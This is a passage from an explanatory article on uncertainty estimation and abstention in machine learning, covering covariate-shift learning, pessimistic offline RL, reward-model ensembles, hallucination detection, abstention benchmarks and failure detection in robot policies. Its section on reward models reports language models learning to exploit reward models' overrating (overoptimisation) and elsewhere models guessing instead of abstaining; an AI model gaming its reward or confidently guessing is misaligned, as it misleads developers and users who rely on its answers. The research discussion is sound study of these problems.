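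Rejectron is better suited to a hospital that can review a day's scans together than to a car that must react immediately to its first closed lane, although a fleet could record unlabelled scenes in a new city before launching there. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture of lower and upper case. A variant of Rejectron kept accuracy high while rejecting mostly capitals. When unrepresentative data makes a face classifier fail mostly on dark-skinned people, they prefer collecting more diverse data to relying on abstention, even at greater expense, because the system would otherwise reject one group far more often than others.

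### Putting a price on abstention

Kalai and Kanade return to Chow's cost model, in which an error costs 1 and an abstention costs c. Their algorithm considers every rule g that fits the training data and chooses the probability a_i of abstaining on each deployment input x_i to minimise the worst possible average cost:

min over a, max over g, of (1/n) Σ_i [a_i · c + (1 − a_i) · 1{g(x_i) ≠ h(x_i)}]

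The term 1{…} is 1 when g and h disagree and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 different serial numbers and an abstention loss of c = 0.1, answering "fine" every time gives an average loss of at most 0.001, because at most one answer is wrong, while abstaining every time gives an average loss of 0.1. The algorithm therefore answers, even though the data don't determine the correct answer for any single item.

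If d_TV is the total variation distance between the training and deployment inputs, the expected cost satisfies:

expected cost ≤ c · d_TV + 2d log₂(3n)/n

Suppose 10% of deployment inputs come from uncovered conditions and the rest follow the training distribution, so d_TV is 0.1. For the linear classifier with a million examples, the second term is about 0.0005 and the total is about 0.0105. Abstaining on every input would give a loss of 0.1, and answering every input could give about the same loss.

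More data from familiar conditions reduces only the second term. The first term is the loss due to missing data, and the developer can lower it by collecting examples of the uncovered conditions or by reducing the loss from using the fallback. The assumptions are similar to Rejectron's, so the first term is reliable only if the correct rule is in the class and doesn't change.

### Refusing a whole test set

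Both algorithms repeatedly search for the rule with the fewest errors on a set of labelled examples. This search is NP-hard even for some simple classes of rules, so no known method is fast in every case. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaces it with a somewhat easier task, learning when noise affects only one of the two labels. The paper also proves that this task is equivalent to the covariate-shift problem itself, so no easier task would be enough.

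Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, made the problem easier by letting the learner reject a whole set of deployment inputs. If it accepts the set, its classifier must have a low error rate on it. If the inputs follow the training distribution, the learner must accept them with high probability. Without the second condition, the learner could satisfy the first by rejecting every set.

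The main test compares the moments of the training and test sets, which are averages of single features and of products of up to k features. If the moments match closely, the learner fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. The test works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match, the average squared difference is about the same on both sets. With k = 4, there are about 4.6 million moments to compare for 100 features, and about 3.7 trillion for a small colour image with 3,072 features.

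The method covers linear classifiers and decision trees, among others, but it assumes that the training inputs follow a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, which is not true of photographs. Klivans and colleagues also proved that for some classes, including convex sets, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of features, much faster than for ordinary learning.

The original test can reject a set of inputs because of a shift much smaller than the error rate the developer would accept. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives versions that tolerate a shift about as large as that error rate. It also gives the first algorithms that can reject individual inputs without their running time growing exponentially with the number of features, again for simple training distributions. These algorithms search for a polynomial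 whose square is much larger on average in deployment than in training, then reject the inputs where the polynomial takes extreme values.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to neural networks that predict a number. For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, the running time is manageable if the training inputs are bounded and meet a further technical condition. The error bound also includes the lowest combined error on the training and deployment data that any single network in the class achieves. Nobody can measure this error without deployment labels, and concept shift can make it large even when every input resembles the training data.

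These assumptions about the training data are hard to avoid. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed that without them, refusing whole sets is essentially as hard as rejecting single inputs. A learner refuses a set when it finds evidence that the deployment inputs differ from the training inputs. The proof combines many pieces of such evidence to locate the regions where deployment inputs greatly outnumber training inputs, so that inputs in those regions can be rejected. Researchers believe that rejecting single inputs is intractable even for linear classifiers, and if so, refusing whole sets is too.

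The paper also shows that a learner can avoid this problem for linear classifiers. It can work efficiently with any training distribution if it can request labels for inputs of its own choosing before it sees the deployment inputs. In practice, requesting these labels is targeted data collection, so here the data make good abstention possible.

### Pessimism when only one good option is needed

A system that chooses actions can sometimes manage with less data than one that must answer every question, because it needs only one good option. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, on a fixed set of records without trying anything new. Suppose a hospital's records cover two treatments for similar patients:

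| Treatment | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 65% |
| B | 4 | 4 | 100% | 26% |

A policy that picks the treatment with the highest observed recovery rate chooses B. Even if B's true rate is only 50%, all four patients would recover one time in 16. With 100 such treatments, each tried on four patients, at least one would have a perfect record more than 99% of the time. The policy would nearly always choose a bad treatment because it has so little data on each one.

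A pessimistic policy instead picks the option with the highest lower confidence bound. The bounds in the table subtract a margin of b = √(ln 80/(2n)) from each observed rate, where n is the number of patients behind that rate. At least 95% of the time, both observed rates are within their margins of the true rates. The margin is about 5 percentage points for A and 74 for B, so the policy chooses A.

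If μ is a treatment's true recovery rate and L its lower bound, then whenever the margins are valid:

μ(chosen) ≥ L(chosen) ≥ L(best) ≥ μ(best) − 2b(best)

The first step holds because L is a valid lower bound, and the second because the policy chooses the treatment with the highest L. The third holds because the observed rate for the best treatment is at most b below its true rate, and the policy subtracts another b. The loss is therefore at most 2b(best), however little data there is on the other treatments. If A is the best treatment, the loss is at most about 9 percentage points.

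Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a similar result for sequences of decisions. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each action's estimated value. The loss then depends only on how well the data cover the situations the best policy would encounter and the actions it would take. For problems with a linear structure, they show that no method can do much better with the same data.

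In this case, the uncertainty estimate does replace missing data, because the hospital can avoid bad treatments without data from a thousand patients on each one. It still needs data on a good treatment. If B actually cured 95% of patients, the pessimistic policy would still choose A, and the cure rate would be 25 percentage points lower than with B. The policy falls back on a familiar action, so it has no safe choice if every familiar action is dangerous.

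The guarantee also requires records from the same environment in which the policy will act. If doctors gave treatment B only to patients who looked healthier, for reasons they didn't record, its recovery rate would be misleading no matter how many patients received it. The penalty must also be at least as large as the estimation error wherever that error could affect the choice of policy. A developer comparing two treatments can calculate such a penalty by counting patients, but there is no comparable count for a neural network that extrapolates to a new situation.

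### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models face this problem when they train on human preferences. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. With enough training, the language model can learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, which is called overoptimisation. A practical form of pessimism is to train an ensemble of several reward models and use the lowest score, or lower the average score when the models disagree.

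*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this using a much larger reward model in place of human judges to measure the "true" reward. In best-of-n sampling, where the system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, pessimistic ensembles eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. When the researchers instead trained the language model by reinforcement learning, ensembles usually beat a single reward model, but eliminating overoptimisation also required a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. That penalty keeps the model closer to familiar answers, so the ensemble's uncertainty was not solely responsible for the result.

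The models in that ensemble were fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, which saves compute but makes shared errors more likely. Suppose each of five reward models overrates one bad answer in ten. If their errors are independent, all five overrate the same bad answer only once in 100,000. Among 100 bad answers, the chance that all five overrate at least one is about 0.1%. If their errors are identical, that chance is more than 99.99%. Searching for a high score makes this worse because it favours answers that all the models overrate.

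*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites a 2023 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles work better when each member is pretrained with its own random seed, which fits the concern about shared errors. But the 2024 paper itself saves compute by giving the reward models a common network and separate final layers, which leaves less room for their scores to differ. Separate pretraining takes far more compute, and members trained on the same human judgements can still share the mistakes in those judgements. The lowest score in an ensemble is therefore not the valid lower bound that the theorem requires, and a developer who relies on it needs to check high-scoring answers against fresh human judgements.

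## Language models and robot policies

Reward models score a language model's answers during training. Once the model is in use, it needs an uncertainty score for answers that nobody has checked, and most scores designed for image classifiers suit language models poorly. Outsiders often can't tell whether a question resembles the training data, because the data are vast and the developer may not disclose them. The same answer can be worded in many ways, and one early mistake can make the rest of the response wrong. Similarly, when such a model controls a robot, a wrong movement may not cause a visible failure until many steps later.

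### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) name out-of-distribution prompts as one cause of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. Their example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which they say may be unlikely in the training data. But the riddle is well known, and without access to a given model's training data, nobody can tell how often it appears there, if at all.

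Gaps in factual knowledge are easier to define. Kalai and colleagues apply the Good–Turing estimate to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of the birthday mentions in new text of the same kind would be for people whose birthday the model has never seen. A model that imitates its training text will state birthdays for these people about as often as the text does, and each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. They prove that a calibrated model's error rate can't be much below 20%. With 100 million training examples, the bound is 18%, even if the training text contains no errors.

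This bound applies to models that have only learned to imitate text. A program that looks up a fixed set of answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, also concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. To abstain, the model needs a score that separates the birthdays it has learned from the ones it is guessing.

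### Semantic entropy

Applied directly to text, the entropy used for classifiers would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it over meanings instead:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, ten in their main experiments.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
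3. Add up the probability P(c) of the answers in each group c, and compute −Σ P(c) ln P(c) over the groups.

If a developer doesn't expose the model's probabilities, each group's share of the samples can be used to estimate its probability, P(c). In tests, this worked about as well as using the model's probabilities.

Suppose a model answers ten times which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Seven answers name KRAS G12C, which is correct, two name KRAS G12D and one names something else. The semantic entropy is:

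−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats

Ten answers with ten different meanings score ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten answers name the same wrong protein, the score is 0 and nothing triggers the fallback.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random seed. It therefore works better for gaps in the data than for mistakes in it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. A model that has learned a popular myth, however, will repeat it every time. A gap can also produce consistent errors if the model extends a familiar pattern to a case where it doesn't hold, as with the car that learned to rely on orange cones.

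The main experiments tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions. Here the AUROC measures how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones.

| Score | Labelled examples needed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.790 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | Up to 20, in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | None | 0.691 |
| Classifier on internal activations | 400 per set of questions | 0.687 |

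The grouping step can cause false alarms. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some of its answers were "1998" while others were "1 October 1998". The year doesn't imply the full date, so the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer. A question with many right answers, such as a request to name any French city, would also get a high uncertainty score.

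The performance of semantic entropy depends heavily on the test. On its own benchmark, *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy, against 0.825 for its combination of 31 features. The comparison favours the new method because its inventors chose the benchmark, but it still suggests that semantic entropy will not reach 0.79 on every task.

### Errors that build on each other

Two samples of a biography or report may differ only because they cover different topics. Farquhar and colleagues handle this by splitting the text into claims and generating questions that each claim would answer. They sample three new answers to each question and average the semantic entropy. On 150 claims from biographies by GPT-4, this detected errors better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

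A language model's later claims depend on its earlier ones. If a model invents a law degree for someone, its next sentences may describe a legal career consistent with that degree. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this effect in Qwen3 models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, an unsupported claim was 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on later fabrications in a run than on the first, and the later ones were nearly four times as numerous.

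The preprint calls such detectors blind to follow-on errors, which is too strong, because the scores fell by only about a third. The comparison also covers only unsupported claims, so it doesn't establish how many more would pass a given threshold. Still, a system that checks claims one at a time should treat everything after a flagged claim with suspicion, even when the later scores look normal.

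The title is also misleading. From the start of an answer to its end, the rate of unsupported claims rose from 63% to about 72% in the smallest Qwen3 model, a 14% increase, and from 11% to about 28% in the largest, a 153% increase. The largest model's accuracy fell faster but remained much higher throughout.

### Stated confidence and internal activations

Prompting a model to state its confidence, in words or as a percentage, takes much less computing than sampling ten answers. A developer can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability the model assigns to "True" as the confidence estimate, as in the second row of the table.

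*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which confidence stated in words worked poorly as an uncertainty score and generalised badly. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning improves this kind of score, and a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that, with the right prompt, larger models give better calibrated estimates of their own correctness. Farquhar and colleagues saw signs of the same trend, so their figure of 0.698 may understate what current models can do.

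OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Models learn to state their confidence, just as they learn to produce other outputs. If training never compared a model's stated confidence with its errors on a topic, there is no reason to expect that confidence to reflect the true error rate there.

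Another option is to train a classifier on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. Farquhar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the final layer to predict whether each answer was right. It had the lowest AUROC in the table even though its labelled examples came from the same set of questions as the test, and it did worse when they came from another set. The classifier has its own data coverage problem, because it learns which patterns accompany errors on the questions it has seen, and new questions may not share those patterns.

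Probes of this kind remain attractive because they need only one answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which estimate semantic entropy from activations with less compute, and newer linear probes for long answers. Like semantic entropy itself, a probe that estimates it is weak at detecting errors the model makes consistently.

A model's activations can sometimes contain warning signs that are missing from its answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. In such cases, a developer may need to improve how the signal is used more than the signal itself.

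### Questions that should get no answer

If a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, a good response asks for it. AbstentionBench tests this behaviour with 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 questions a model shouldn't answer directly. Some leave out essential details or rest on a false premise, while others have no known answer. Kirichenko and colleagues made questions from several maths and science datasets unanswerable by deleting the information before the final sentence. A small language model judged whether each response abstained, with 88% accuracy on responses that people had also labelled.

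They tested 20 models and mainly report recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference on average.

Training models to reason made them abstain less. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on maths and science. When one of them, s1.1, was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose while its abstention stayed flat or fell. The written reasoning often contained doubts, but the final answer was definite. Two models are a small sample, but another experiment had a similar result. In the Tülu 3 series, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, abstention fell after reinforcement learning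 on tasks with checkable answers.

Most of these questions test whether a model detects a fault in the question rather than a gap in its own training. An exception is FreshQA, where the correct answers had changed since the models' training data ended. On this real distribution shift, the more accurate models tended to abstain less, which may be because models that recall facts better also recall outdated facts better.

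Models abstained more often when the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, described the situations in which they shouldn't answer, and they made few additional unnecessary refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying problem. It is still worth doing because it takes almost no effort, but like Waymo's blackout alert, it helps only with situations that somebody has listed.

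### Why models learn to guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Under Chow's rule, the best confidence threshold is then zero, because abstaining scores the same as an error. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining and the tenth may give partial credit.

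They propose that each question state a confidence target t. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns none and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model is right with probability p, answering has an expected score of:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a target of 75%, the paper's formula gives a penalty of 3 points, although the paper lists it as 2.

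Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the other 40. A second model gives the same 60 answers and guesses on the rest, getting 10 right and 30 wrong. Ordinary scoring gives the first model 60 points and the second 70. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the first model still scores 60, but the second scores 70 − 30 × 3 = −20.

The mathematics is simple and correct, but it doesn't prove that benchmarks cause the behaviour. Whether they do depends on how strongly developers train for high scores. The fall in Tülu 3's abstention is consistent with the argument, since its final training stage rewarded correct answers. However, those rewards came from training tasks, not public leaderboards. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since published the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

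The AbstentionBench models date from 2024 and early 2025. For more recent models, the website Live in the Future reports hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and none of the three is its developer's newest model.

GPT-5.5 also answered 57% of the questions correctly. Its 86% hallucination rate is the share of the remaining 43% on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Out of 100 questions, it would get 57 right, get 37 wrong and abstain on six, for an answer rate of 94% and a selective risk of about 39%. The three models have similar scores for general ability on the same page, so the large differences in hallucination rate suggest that abstention depends on how a model is trained as well as on how capable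 it is. A developer choosing a model for a task where errors have serious consequences should therefore compare abstention separately from accuracy.

### Robots that ask for help

A robot can use a language model as a planner that picks the next action from a list of options. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Allen Ren and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when the planner should consult a person. The robot acts on its own if the prediction set contains only one action and asks for help if it contains several.

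Suppose someone tells a robot to put the cup in the dishwasher, and there are two cups on the table. The planner assigns a probability of 55% to the blue cup, 40% to the white cup and 5% to a plate. With a cut-off of 15%, both cups remain as options, so the robot asks which one. If the planner had assigned 97% to the blue cup, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

A guarantee for each step is much weaker over a long task. If the prediction set at each of ten steps has an independent 90% chance of including the right action, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. The developer can avoid this by calibrating on whole tasks, scoring each task by its worst step. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) cautions that dependence between steps and distribution shift can each undermine conformal guarantees.

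Asking for help works best when the instruction is ambiguous, because the person who gave it can clarify it. It is less reliable in conditions the training data doesn't cover. If that data included no wooden bowls that water would ruin, the planner may assign 97% probability to washing one. The prediction set then contains only that wrong action, so the robot doesn't ask. The right action may also be missing from the list of candidates.

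### Unfamiliar scenes and failed tasks

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements directly instead of choosing from a list of options. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) tested ways to detect when such a model is about to fail. It ran the model π0.5 through 6,000 simulated attempts at tabletop tasks, with changes to the objects' positions, their appearance or the surroundings.

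Their own method makes four copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, gives all five models the same observation, and measures how much their planned movements differ. This needs no extra training, but the copies can share the original model's mistakes because they all derive from it. Reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model can share mistakes for the same reason.

Two rival methods measure how novel the model's internal features are. One computes their distance to the nearest cluster of features from successful runs. The other, random network distillation, trains a small network to copy a fixed random network on features from successful runs. A large copying error suggests that the features are unfamiliar. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling failed attempts from successful ones.

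| Condition | Robot's success rate | Cluster distance | Random network distillation | Perturbed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed appearance, spatial tasks | 98% | 0.873 | 0.968 | 0.947 |
| Changed appearance, long tasks | 67% | 0.362 | 0.542 | 0.878 |
| Moved objects, object tasks | 21% | 0.369 | 0.604 | 0.640 |
| Average of all 12 simulated conditions | 58% | 0.625 | 0.736 | 0.866 |
| Real robot, new cup colour | 60% | 0.822 | 0.948 | 0.862 |

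In two of these rows, cluster distance was worse than guessing, so successful attempts tended to look less familiar than failed ones. Lee and Har note that a robot can succeed while its internal features are far from those of its earlier successes. A detector that stopped the robot whenever it encountered something new would interrupt many of these attempts. The highest novelty score should also be treated with caution, because the robot succeeded 98% of the time, leaving only 11 failures to detect.

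Perturbed copies did best on average, but they were least useful in the object tasks when objects had been moved. The robot failed four times out of five in that setting, and the best AUROC was only 0.640. In another set of tasks with moved objects, the robot picked up a bowl correctly but put it down where the plate used to be. If several copies have memorised the same position, they may agree on the wrong movement.

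On a real arm, Lee and Har trained the model to pick up a green cup and tested it with a black one. Random network distillation performed best, perhaps because in a single narrow task anything unfamiliar is more likely to cause a failure. The perturbation method needs no training, but the size of its random changes had to be tuned. The best size was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm, where a size of 0.3 reduced the AUROC to 0.40. Lee and Har chose the value using ten failed attempts with the green cup.

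When the perturbation method detected a simulated failure, it raised the alarm 56% of the way through the attempt on average. That may be early enough to stop a robot arm from misplacing a bowl, but it is too late if the arm has already knocked something over.

### What the OpenVLA test can establish

Mahato and Ren tested OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, on simulated tasks. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced its success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed attempts, the classifier picked out those steps with an AUROC of 0.972. Using variation in the model's actions under small changes to the image gave an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

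The 0.972 is not evidence that the classifier would predict new failures, as Mahato and Ren stress. They trained and tested it on separate runs of the same five tasks, with the same starting positions and random seed, so it could have learned to recognise a particular starting position or how much time had passed in an attempt. A heuristic set the failure times, and nobody audited them. The classifier was trained to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure, but the test counted only the last 15. Mahato and Ren describe the result as a retrospective separation of steps and call for tests with new starting positions and seeds.

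The same classifier's AUROC fell to 0.689 when the camera image was shifted instead of partly covered. This was still better than chance, so the classifier had learned more than how to detect a black rectangle. But these tests also reused the tasks and starting positions, and performance could be lower on new ones.

The model never failed in 100 attempts with changed colours, so there were no failures to detect. This could be another case in which an unfamiliar image does no harm. But the result is odd, because the same model failed in 43 of 100 attempts with unaltered images, so the recorded outcomes are worth checking before relying on them.

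Despite its high AUROC, the classifier gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per attempt on unaltered images. The threshold came from those same runs, so new runs could produce more. If each warning called a person, 100 ordinary attempts would generate 332 requests. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of requests, but it would also delay or remove some warnings before real failures.

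## Testing whether the uncertainty signal works

A signal with a high AUROC can still be impractical, as the OpenVLA classifier was, because each metric informs a different decision.

### What each metric is for

| Metric | What it measures | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How often a random bad input has a higher uncertainty score than a random good one | Which score to develop, before there is a threshold |
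| False-positive rate at 95% detection | The share of good inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of bad ones | How many false alarms the fallback must handle |
| Expected calibration error | The average gap between confidence and accuracy | Whether to use the confidence directly in Chow's rule |
| Area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) | Selective risk averaged over all answer rates | Which pairing of model and score to choose |
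| Generalised version (AUGRC) | Wrong answers given, as a share of all inputs, averaged over all answer rates | The same choice, with less weight on a few confident errors |

Some studies count an input as "bad" if it is OOD, and others if the model gets it wrong, so two AUROCs may measure different abilities. The AUROC also doesn't depend on how common bad inputs are. In the million-input example, three quarters of the alerts were false alarms, which a developer couldn't have learned from an AUROC.

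Two different measures are often called the false-positive rate. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats OOD inputs as the positives, so its rate counts in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as OOD, whereas the rate used for ODIN counts OOD inputs that were missed. Setting the threshold in *OpenOOD v1.5* requires samples of OOD inputs, which ODIN's threshold does not.

To compute the expected calibration error, a developer sorts the answers into bins by confidence. With n answers in total and n_b of them in bin b, the error is:

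Σ_b (n_b/n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

A model can have a low expected calibration error and still be overconfident in some conditions. Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of clear-road and fog images, and the model's average confidence is 90% for both. It is right 98% of the time on clear roads and 82% of the time in fog. The bin's overall accuracy is 90%, so the bin adds nothing to the calibration error, although the model is overconfident by eight points in fog.

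The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against the answer rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the area under the curve as the plain average of selective risk at equally spaced answer rates. This average suits a researcher comparing methods without knowing how people will use them. A developer whose fallback can take 5% of inputs should look at the selective risk at an answer rate of 95%.

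### When a better AUROC leaves more errors

Suppose a model gets two of ten inputs wrong, and two uncertainty scores rank the same ten answers from most to least confident.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Places of the two errors | 6th and 7th | 1st and 10th |
| AUROC | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Selective risk when answering 5 of 10 | 0% | 20% |
| Selective risk when answering 8 of 10 | 25% | 12.5% |
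| AURC | 0.112 | 0.303 |
| AUGRC | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Suppose a model gets two of ten cases wrong, which gives 16 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Score A ranks the wrong answer as less confident in ten of these pairs and score B in eight, so A has the higher AUROC. But if the fallback can take only two cases, B is the better choice because it removes one error and A removes neither. If the fallback can take five, A is better because it removes both errors and B removes only one.

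Score A has the lower (better) AURC and AUGRC. The two scores differ nearly threefold on AURC but only by a quarter on AUGRC. B's most confident answer is wrong, so its selective risk is 100% when the system answers one input and 50% when it answers two, and both values count at full weight in the AURC. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gives confident errors too much influence. In a test with 10,000 inputs, an error ranked first adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking, but only twice as much to the AUGRC.

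If a is the model's accuracy and the AUROC measures how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones, then:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

A better score reduces the first term. The second remains even with a perfect score, and only a more accurate model can reduce it.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, one method had higher accuracy and ranked its predictions better than a score based on dropout, but its AURC was worse because of a few of its 446 errors, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

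A safety engineer may still want confident errors to count heavily, since almost any threshold lets them through, but the extra weight should reflect the harm they do. In the AURC, the extra weight comes from dividing by the small number of answered inputs at answer rates too low for anyone to use.

### Counting errors instead of OOD labels

Many papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aim to catch a classifier's errors, but test whether a detector can tell one dataset from another. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object to this mismatch in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Under covariate shift, the OOD label is subjective because there is no clear threshold for how blurred a photograph must be to count as unfamiliar. The usual test also rewards a detector for accepting every familiar image, including those the classifier gets wrong.

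One proposal is to score the whole system on the errors it lets through. The system can avoid such an error by answering correctly or by abstaining, and a fair measure has to count both. AUROC counts only the second, and it can even rise when a method makes the classifier worse, if the extra errors are easy to detect.

ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the classifier's confidence in the true class. On CIFAR-100, it separated errors from correct answers better than softmax confidence averaged over dropout passes did. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and its area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, where lower is better) was 0.067 against ConfidNet's 0.073. Jaeger and colleagues recommended the AURC for such comparisons, but two years later some of the same researchers proposed replacing it with the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC).

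Their own comparison covered new classes, corrupted images and new varieties of known classes. Softmax confidence, with or without dropout, was the best or nearly the best score on everything except new classes. With a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance had a slightly better AURC than softmax when the new classes came from CIFAR-10 (0.219 against 0.238, where lower is better). On new varieties of known classes, its AURC was more than twice that of softmax (0.158 against 0.070). The comparison didn't include ensembles, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that they do better than softmax.

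The study also found that numerical precision can distort such a test. At the usual 32-bit precision, many high softmax values round to exactly 1, which erases their order. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.859 at 32 bits and 0.949 at 64. A researcher who compared a new score with the 32-bit baseline could report a nine-point gain that came entirely from rounding.

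Scoring errors requires the right answer to every test input, while an OOD label requires only knowing where the input came from. The error labels also change whenever the developer retrains the model. This extra work is hard to avoid for a system meant to prevent errors, because a developer who never checks the answers can't know whether abstaining on an input helped.

### What the public benchmarks shift

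OpenOOD v1.5 tests image classifiers on new classes. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets in which the hospital, camera, country or user changes. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) uses weather, translation and driving data, mostly from the technology company Yandex's services.

| Benchmark | Source of the shift | Realism | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD v1.5 | New classes, and optionally changes in image quality and style | Low to moderate, since it combines existing image collections | Separation of OOD from familiar images |
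| WILDS | New places, times, devices and groups of people | High, since experts in each field helped choose the shifts | Accuracy |
| Shifts | New climates and seasons, for example | High, since most data come from working services | Errors and uncertainty together |

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images and found that none was best overall. On the harder CIFAR-10 tests, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.906 and softmax confidence 0.880, but on the harder ImageNet tests, nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.711 and softmax confidence 0.760. Earlier studies had tuned their detectors on the same OOD images they used for the final test. OpenOOD v1.5 corrects this by tuning on one set of unfamiliar classes and testing on another.

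A second version of the benchmark counts blurred and restyled images of known classes as familiar. On ImageNet, this lowered most detectors' AUROC by more than ten points, and softmax confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608. The standard classifier was right on only 54% of the enlarged familiar set, so the test penalises detectors for flagging many images that the classifier misclassified. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless treat the lower scores as a weakness of the detectors. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes a better rule for an abstaining system: count a shifted image as familiar only if the classifier gets it right.

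WILDS shows how much accuracy a model can lose when it moves to a new setting. A tumour classifier was right on 93.2% of new tissue images from the hospitals in its training data and 70.3% of images from another hospital. Part of this drop could be because the new hospital's images are harder for any model. Koh and colleagues also left out real shifts that caused no large drop, such as moving an object detector for driving to new locations. WILDS is therefore good for testing how a system handles harmful shifts, but not for estimating how often shifts are harmful. A developer who uses it to test abstention has to add the uncertainty score.

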